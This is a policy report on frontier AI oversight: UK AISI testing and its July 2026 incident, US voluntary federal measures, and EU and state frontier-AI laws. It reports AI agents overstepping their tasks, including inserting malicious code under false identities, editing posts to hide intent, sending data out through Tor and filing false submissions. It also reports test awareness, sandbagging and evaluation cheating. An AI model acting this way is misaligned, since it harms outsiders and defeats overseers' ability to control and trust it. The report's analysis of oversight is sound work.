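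Developers may cite a model's failure to show dangerous abilities in tests as evidence that it is safe to release. In 2024, AISI published a template for arguing, as part of a safety case, that a model lacks offensive cyber abilities. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Such an argument is weak unless the testers tried hard to prove it wrong.

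Tests can also become too easy. AISI tracks progress with a measure called the time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes, meaning it succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a human expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' time horizons were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, then far exceeded even this faster trend.

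Nobody could say with confidence by how much. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. It had a limit of 2.5 million tokens a task, which AISI keeps low so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. AISI is building harder tests, including ranges with active defences, but for now it may only be able to tell a minister who asks how dangerous the newest model is that the model's abilities exceed what the test can measure.

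A model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together part of the institute's research history. A model with that much information could underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and AISI has evaluated ten methods for detecting this. Test awareness is the biggest problem when testers want to know how a model will behave unsupervised, because a model can behave well for the length of a test even though it cannot fake a skill it lacks.

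Scores can also be too high. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the answer in a way the testers did not intend may score well without having the skill they wanted to measure. To check for this, someone has to read the record of what the model did, which contains a lot of text when the task is long.

Testers who receive a model shortly before its release have little time for this. They run fewer attempts and do less elicitation, so they are more likely to miss something. The developer can also keep improving the model after testing ends, so the results can be out of date by the time customers get the product. AISI's two sets of results for Mythos Preview came from different versions of the model, and only the later version completed both ranges.

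The institute may not receive the model at all. The September 2026 request to let American testers go first reportedly came from the US Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Kelly, a senior American official told the news site Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. In October Narayan, the British minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not promise that this would continue. He said a country that depends on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

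Developers can also withdraw access out of caution. After three incidents in tests of its models, Anthropic paused all outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The pause stopped outsiders from running these tests on the newest models just when those models had begun to misbehave.

### The July 2026 incident

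Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents that AISI was testing took action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed this in August in its *Incident Report* (2026).

The test compared a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' classifiers. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the task. Two of these actions came from one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs, although many were part of one agent's sustained effort.

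That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several false identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged its earlier posts, it edited them to look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but conceded that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance rather than any technical barrier. The agents had used an internet connection that the institute gave them. They had not escaped from their sandbox, a point Scientific American also reported.

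AISI's security team noticed on the morning of 28 July that data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but it came from general network monitoring up to three days after the behaviour began, because AISI had no live monitoring of the test itself. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, said in a statement that relying on detection after the event would not be enough.

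This was partly due to faulty design, because in some runs an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had explicitly told them to leave outsiders alone, and AISI could not establish whether they understood that they were contacting real people. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

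AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run and reassessed how it designs them. The National Cyber Security Centre helped, and AISI was resuming most of its testing that week. Under the plan it set out in August, staff must justify internet access for each test, check that the model can solve the task by the intended route, and assume that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions.

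Private testers had made comparable mistakes. According to OpenAI, Irregular, an Israeli testing firm, accidentally connected a test environment to the internet, and an OpenAI model broke into a real website, apparently treating it as part of the simulation. Irregular was also the outside tester in incidents with models from Anthropic and Meta. AISI, a government institute with close links to the intelligence services, had therefore done little better at containment than a start-up, and it too needs outside checks. AISI said it intended to have METR review its own incident independently, but the two were still settling what the review would cover.

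Stricter containment can make tests less realistic, because real attackers have the internet and a model without it may look less capable than it is. AISI therefore wants to keep some tightly controlled connections. But Anthropic now requires outside testers to run its models in hardened sandboxes with no internet access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. If it holds AISI to the same terms, Anthropic will decide how realistic a government's test of its own model can be.

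## Voluntary oversight by the United States federal government

No U.S. federal law requires a developer to show the government a frontier model before releasing it. The Trump administration has relied on companies' voluntary cooperation, which it sought through an executive order in June 2026 and an agreement with six companies in September. In October it created a task force to work out what the government's role should be.

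### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. An executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot place new duties on private companies unless an existing law allows it. A May draft would have given the government 90 days to examine a model. Trump delayed signing after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, an investor who advises him on AI, and the final order allows 30 days, according to a consultant quoted by PPC Land.

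Much of the order is about defending government and business networks from hackers who use AI. For example, Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse that pools information about software flaws and coordinates repairs. Section 3 covers the models themselves. In it, he gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the Pentagon's codebreaking and electronic spying service) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop classified benchmarks of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". NIST, the parent of the centre now called CAISSI, has only a consulting role, and the order does not mention the centre.

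A model that scores above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes this decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and Pentagon officials. The wording does not make clear whether the director sets the threshold, rules on individual models, or does both.

A developer that chooses to take part can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days, under agreed rules on secrecy and intellectual property, before sharing the model with "other trusted partners". That sharing may happen well before the public can use the model. These partners are organisations that get a powerful model early to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Under the order, developers and the government select them together.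 Anthropic was already running such a scheme for Mythos with large technology companies and banks, and announced another 150 members on the day Trump signed the order, according to Fortune (2026).

The final provision of Section 3 does not authorise agencies to require a licence, permit or advance clearance for developing or releasing a model, so a company that never contacts the government breaks no rule.

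The NSA can test any model it can obtain for itself, including every product on sale and every open-weight model, and it can designate a model as covered without anyone's permission. Developers cannot opt out of this oversight, as Breaking Defense (2026) reports, but the order does not require them to hand over models they have not released.

The agencies finalised the testing framework on Monday 3 August, two days after their deadline. CBS News reported in September that they had still not published it. On 9 October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) was still calling for public criteria for choosing trusted partners. The case for keeping the benchmarks secret does not apply to the terms on which companies take part. Without knowing those terms, outsiders cannot judge how much the government learns from its 30 days.

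### What a hacking benchmark leaves out

The order covers models based on their hacking ability and mentions neither biology nor AI research done by AI. A model that gave excellent advice on growing a virus but was mediocre at breaking into networks would stay below the threshold, so the government would not have even a voluntary procedure for seeing it early.

This gap may be smaller than it looks for general-purpose models, because the strongest models tend to be strong at many things. Officials who have a covered model for 30 days could also test its knowledge of biology if the developer agreed, though the order does not require them to. The gap is much wider for biological AI models, which developers train on data such as genomes and proteins. Such a model might help design a dangerous sequence but would score zero on a hacking test.

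Both the timing and the test are unsuited to runaway self-improvement. The 30-day period comes just before a developer shares a model with outside partners, so it never begins for a company that keeps a model to itself and uses it to build the next one. Such a company may choose to consult the government about a model under development, but that consultation concerns the model's skill at hacking. In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

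President Biden's revoked order had a broader trigger, the size of the training run, regardless of the model's capabilities. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, describes the change between the two orders as a shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protection from cyber-attacks.

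### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of six technology companies: Amodei of Anthropic, Musk of xAI, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord is one page long, and Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes most of it.

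Each company promises four layers of control and audit. First, it monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that the models do not break into computer systems. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works and fixes any failures. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company fixes the problems found.

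On paper, this goes further than the June order. It lists biosecurity, and the monitoring starts during training, when a company might first notice that a model could help someone make a pathogen. It does not list automated AI research, although a promise to monitor a model's alignment during training is somewhat relevant.

The third layer matters most to outsiders, but it is loosely defined. Each company chooses its own auditor. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass audits that measured quite different things. The findings go to the company's own directors, and none of the four commitments requires a company to publish them or show them to the government.

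Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force and created no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The signatories conceded that it might make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in July and September 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 came from companies that already had safety teams, which gives some reason to doubt that another promise of internal controls will be enough.

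The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Competitors who agree on how to develop a product may face antitrust claims, and according to Crowell & Moring, plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A statute would lower this risk, because companies that obey the same law do not need an agreement with one another. Even a company that dislikes regulation might therefore prefer a modest federal law to an accord.

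### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, with Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as its chair. Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and has no background in technology, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). His vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the members, and Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice among the outside participants.

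*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the group held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. The group has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the government should do about them. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says that Trump wants it to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and the AI companies.

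The charter limits what such a report is likely to propose. Hindustan Times, citing the Wall Street Journal's account of the charter, reports that the task force will leave industry mainly responsible for managing risk. It will review the dangers and the existing channels for reporting hacks and breaches, then recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under powers that agencies already hold. The administration can extend the task force's work past 120 days or hand its functions to an agency.

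At the same meeting, members agreed to commission the president's science advisers to write a separate study of AI risk. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and "dual-use" applications (those with both peaceful and harmful uses), and "model control and accountability". These topics could include both a pathogen made with AI's help and a model that escapes its developer's control, neither of which the June order addressed. But Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, has argued against heavy government testing. If the study reaches the same conclusion, critics will find it hard to tell whether it was based on the evidence or on his influence.

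Clayton may also let the companies set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). He knows the model from finance, where a private body, FINRA, writes rules for stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. FINRA has that power because federal law requires most brokers to join it and the Securities and Exchange Commission to oversee it. Without a similar law, an AI organisation could do little about a company that left.

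### A duty to report incidents

On 8 October, before the task force's first formal meeting, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, 19 of them in August. Nobody processed the applications, and the model had not hacked the department's systems. Another Anthropic submission, a false tip about an unsolved murder, had gone to the Philadelphia police.

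The next day the leaders of the task force told all AI companies that they must immediately report incidents involving their models and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, noted that the statement left enforcement and penalties unclear. In the statement, the leaders cited no law but appealed to national security and to a memorandum of understanding with the companies.

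A company that reported nothing would therefore break no rule that the task force has identified. It would still take a risk, because the same administration made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models in June. Fear of similar action may lead to more reports than a small statutory fine would, but a company cannot know in advance what it has to report, how soon, or what will happen if it doesn't.

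Michael is supposed to settle some of this. He is building a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, Stan reported. On 12 November he briefed the task force on progress towards national standards for such reports, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Members also discussed how banks, power companies and other critical operators could disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. Early reporting is needed because developers often disclosed their agents' break-ins weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

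Whether incident reporting helps against bioterrorism depends on what counts as an incident. A jailbreak that yields instructions for growing a pathogen should qualify. It is less clear that a company must report a customer who only asks for such instructions, and OpenAI did not tell law enforcement about the users it suspended for such conversations. The scheme is even less suited to runaway self-improvement, because a company whose research suddenly speeds up has suffered no breach and so has nothing to report, even if its models did most of that research.

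By early December the task force had produced its October statement and some work in progress. The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* reports that on 4 November Michael promised to publish a list of all the laws that apply to AI laboratories "in the next week or two". The list does not seem to have appeared by early December.

### Prosecutors as a backstop

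Trump argues that federal law enforcement can deal with people who misuse AI. The Justice Department has a Super Intelligence Task Force for this purpose, set up by a memorandum of 13 October and announced on 5 November. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the task force's leaders, Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, answer to the attorney general, Todd Blanche.

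They are to coordinate criminal and civil cases that involve AI, prevent conflicts between offices, and recommend priorities. They are also to write guidance for prosecutors, advise on legislation, and act as the department's link to Clayton's group. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes a focus on misuse by foreign states, international criminal organisations and fraudsters. The FBI and the department's National Security Division take part, and both would matter in a bioterrorism case.

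On 3 December the department followed with nine pages of guidance for companies. According to Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, the department cited the Accord and told firms to have rigorous controls that catch problems quickly, but insisted that it would not become a "general regulator" of AI. The guidance could give the Accord some indirect force, because prosecutors investigating a signatory over another offence may ask whether it kept the promises it made at the White House.

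Prosecution works better against fraud than against bioterrorism or runaway self-improvement. It usually begins after the harm, and someone prepared to start an epidemic may not care about prison. A company whose models improve faster than its staff can check them may not have committed a crime.

### The argument over voluntary rules

Administration officials mostly cite competition with China. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", because the United States could handle AI's dangers better if it were ahead. Bessent has called warnings of existential risk alarmist and wants the laboratories to take responsibility for finding solutions, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*. Michael warned that unless the public comes to trust the companies, the "535 legislators" in Congress may write a regulation that kills the industry.

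There is also a practical case for the administration's approach. The administration finished the framework two months after the executive order, while Congress has passed no comparable law in three years of debate. A voluntary framework is easier to revise as models change, and companies may share more with officials who can't fine them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the June order.

Competition with China is a weak argument, however, against the lightest requirements, such as reporting a break-in within days, which would take a developer almost no time. The administration came close to accepting this in October, when it declared that giving notice was not optional.

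Critics of the June order focus on the NSA's role. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy research organisation, reads the order as letting the NSA's director both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it. If the benchmark is badly designed, nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to notice. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) also stresses that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, makes the final decision.

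The Federation's remedy is to bring in research centres that the government funds but does not run, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and centres at MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University. They have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners, and cleared federal officials would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time from a review that lasts at most 30 days. These centres also depend on contracts from the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the NSA, whose work they would check, than of the AI companies.

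The NSA has another conflict of interest that using an outside assessor would not remove. It hacks foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so it might want to use a model that is dangerously good at hacking. In a memorandum signed three days after the June order, Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff.

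The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary June framework will have gaps if major developers stay out, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order came with no new money and that storing companies' secrets in federal systems could attract spies. In November the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that it had tested leading chatbots and found weaknesses in their safeguards.

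### What a Democratic Congress could change

Democrats won majorities in the November 2026 elections and take control of Congress in January 2027. Engadget expects them to investigate what the AI companies have done over the past two years. Investigation is the power they can use most easily, because committee chairs choose the subjects of hearings and can usually issue subpoenas without Republican votes. They could demand the unpublished framework, ask which developers have given the NSA access and for how long, and obtain the outside audits that go only to company boards under the Accord. Members of the intelligence committees could examine the classified benchmarks in closed session.

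Making any of the arrangements compulsory would be harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto any that pass, which Congress can override only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Democrats would need support from many Republicans, some of whom have begun to criticise the administration's hands-off approach. Democrats have more leverage over spending, since the government cannot operate without money that Congress approves. They could use it to increase CAISSI's small budget or to require the centre to resume publishing its results.

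Clayton's report is due about six weeks after the new Congress convenes. If he recommends that industry keep managing the risks itself, he may have to defend that advice to committees whose chairs disagree.

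## Laws that already bind frontier developers

Congress has passed no law on frontier models, but the European Union and three American states have. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027, so as of early December 2026 neither binds anyone yet.

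The laws in California, New York and Illinois matter well beyond those states because a developer is unlikely to build a separate model for the rest of the country. Capitol News Illinois (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard.

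### Which developers are covered

All four laws use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

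The states set their threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, the same figure as in President Biden's revoked order. Under California's statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. New York and Illinois use the same wording. All three states reserve the heaviest duties for "large frontier developers", those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

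Compute appeals to legislators because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But it is a rough guide to danger. A developer can train a small model with little compute on the answers of a large one, or improve a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem, and the extra compute that uses does not count towards the threshold. The four laws also cover only general-purpose models, so a biological AI model trained only on genomes falls outside them, whatever its size.

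The Commission can change its threshold without new legislation. California's Department of Technology has to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

### A safety framework and a list of risks

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework describes which capabilities the company treats as dangerous, what precautions it takes when a model has them, how it protects unreleased weights and how it uses outside assessors. It covers decisions to use a model extensively inside the company as well as to release it. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments.

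New York and Illinois adopted nearly the same list as California. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final RAISE Act, requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each item, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them.

All three states define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

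Bioterrorism fits this definition well. The states exclude information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, which amounts to a legal test of uplift. A company therefore cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same one.

The three laws are poorly suited to runaway self-improvement. None of them mentions it, and a company whose models gradually take over its research until its staff can no longer follow the work may never have a "single incident."

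EU rules explicitly cover both dangers. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. The Commission published the details in a Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did, must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

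That chapter requires companies to assess four risks for every such model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For weapons, the company examines whether the model makes an attack significantly easier for malicious people, or significantly increases the harm they could do, at any step from design to use. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The chapter is the only one of these instruments to address runaway self-improvement directly, because it lists self-improvement and the autonomous creation of AI models as possible causes of loss of control.

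For each risk, the company works out how harm could happen, tests the model, estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, and compares the result with limits it set in advance. If the risk exceeds those limits, the company has to add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market.

The AI Act applies to models that a company places on the European market. If a company intends to sell a model, the Code also covers risks that arise during development. But the Act probably does not cover a model that a company keeps permanently for its own research.

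### Reporting incidents and internal use

California gives a developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. In New York and Illinois, the limit is 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Under the EU Code, the deadline depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

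The states define an incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If spies stole a company's best model, the company might not have to report the theft to California, but the Code would require it to tell the EU's AI Office within five days. One kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, requires no injury, but the deception must occur outside a test meant to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Whether OpenAI had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face under SB 53 probably depends on that clause.

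The three states also require a large developer to send them a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the company chooses the schedule, but in New York and Illinois the regulator has to agree to it. The agencies keep the summaries confidential.

This is the closest American law comes to supervising a company whose models build their successors. But developers only have to summarise assessments of catastrophic risk, as the states define it. They do not have to report how much of their research AI now does, or how fast their models are improving.

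The public will learn about incidents mainly from anonymised annual summaries. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, New York's on 1 January 2028 and Illinois's by the start of 2029.

### Audits

Illinois is the only state that requires an outside audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from self-reporting to independent verification. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent.

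The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, though the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid copying. The company must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The state also gets the redacted version, so the auditor may have information that the regulator lacks.

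The auditor checks whether the company has a framework that covers the required subjects, follows it and has adequate internal controls, but does not have to test whether the model can help someone make a pathogen. The EU Code comes closer to requiring such a test. Independent evaluators must test the model itself, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

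California chose a voluntary system for outside assessment of AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on it in 2026, CIO Dive reports. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets up "independent verification organizations" to assess AI models under rules that a state agency will oversee, according to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called these organizations "super-auditors", able to judge whether a model goes beyond minimum legal requirements. Technology trade associations opposed SB 813.

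Both schemes are voluntary for developers, but they could still help Illinois, because its audit rule depends on having enough auditors who understand frontier models and have no stake in the companies that make them.

### Staff who speak out

Employees may be the first to know that a company is ignoring its own framework. California and Illinois forbid developers from punishing employees who tell the authorities or certain managers about a breach of the law or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give whoever uses it monthly updates on the investigation. In California, once an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

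These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices something alarming has to rely on the states' general whistleblower laws. New York's legislators left whistleblower protections and audits out of the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

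### Orders and fines

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or have independent experts do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a company for breaking the rules, refusing access or disobeying an order, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

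By early December, four months after gaining these powers, the Commission had apparently not fined a frontier developer or restricted a model. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The American states have no comparable power to order a model off the market. In California, the attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois, the limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and private citizens cannot sue under either law. Both states also require large developers to file a statement naming their main owners and contacts before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, a small sum for a large developer.

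| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Revenue test for heaviest duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
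| Safety framework | Goes to the AI Office | Public | Public | Public |
| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk |
| Regular report on internal use | None | Usually quarterly | Usually quarterly | Usually quarterly |
| Outside check | Evaluation of the model, with exceptions | Voluntary | None | Annual compliance audit |
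| Special protection for safety staff | EU whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Power to restrict a model | Yes | No | No | No |

### One developer under four laws

A hypothetical company with $600 million in annual revenue trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and plans to sell it in Europe and the United States in early 2027. Its own tests suggest that the model could guide a beginner through much of the work of growing a dangerous virus.

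In Europe, the model is thirty times over the threshold. The company must have notified the Commission and completed its risk assessment, and it cannot sell the model if the risk exceeds the limits the company set for itself. Even if the company decides that the risk is acceptable, the Commission can run its own tests and restrict the model. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of its revenue is $18 million, which equals €15 million at $1.20 to the euro, so the exchange rate would decide which maximum applied.

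Under California's SB 53, the company is a large frontier developer and must publish a summary of the worrying test result when it releases the model. If its framework forbids releasing such a model, releasing it anyway could cost the company $1 million, or one six-hundredth of its revenue. If its framework sets a higher threshold, the company can release the model without breaking SB 53. The test result is not a reportable incident, because nobody has been hurt.

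New York's rules would have much the same result, but with a higher fine for a repeated violation. In Illinois, the company would have to file its ownership statement and report incidents starting in January 2027, but it wouldn't need a framework until 2028. It would also need an auditor in 2028 if its 2027 revenue stayed above $500 million.

Small changes in the company's revenue or training compute would greatly change its duties under state law. If its revenue were $400 million, it would still have to report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but the requirements for a framework, internal-use summaries and an audit would no longer apply. The states' main penalties would not apply either, because they cover only large developers. If its model were instead trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the company would fall outside all three state laws. Its European duties would stay the same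 in both cases.

If the company never sold the model and used it only to design the next one, the AI Act would probably not apply. California would still receive summaries of any internal risk assessments and could penalise the company for breaking its own framework, but it could not order the company to stop.

### Following one's own plan

The state laws mostly require a company to keep its own promises. New York's legislature first passed a stricter rule. Its original version of the RAISE Act, which Counsel Stack reproduces, barred large developers from releasing a model if this created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the replacement in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The replacement dropped the ban. It also cut the maximum penalties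 to a tenth of their original size, so a first violation can cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a repeated one $3 million instead of $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's SB 53 also followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

There is a good argument for the weaker approach. There is no agreed way to measure whether a frontier model is safe, and a passing score written into law would become outdated as quickly as the AI Security Institute's hacking exercises have. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quoted the *International AI Safety Report*'s warning that measures based on limited evidence may turn out to be useless, but that waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. Requiring companies to publish their frameworks lets governments act in the meantime.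 Outsiders can compare the frameworks, and a company that ignores its own breaks the law rather than just damaging its reputation.

A weakness of these laws is that they expose careful companies to more legal risk than careless ones. A developer that promises to withhold any model with a certain biological skill can be fined for releasing one, while a rival that promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards" has committed to little that it could violate. A developer can also loosen its framework and publish the reasons afterwards, and an auditor in Illinois would have to accept the looser version.

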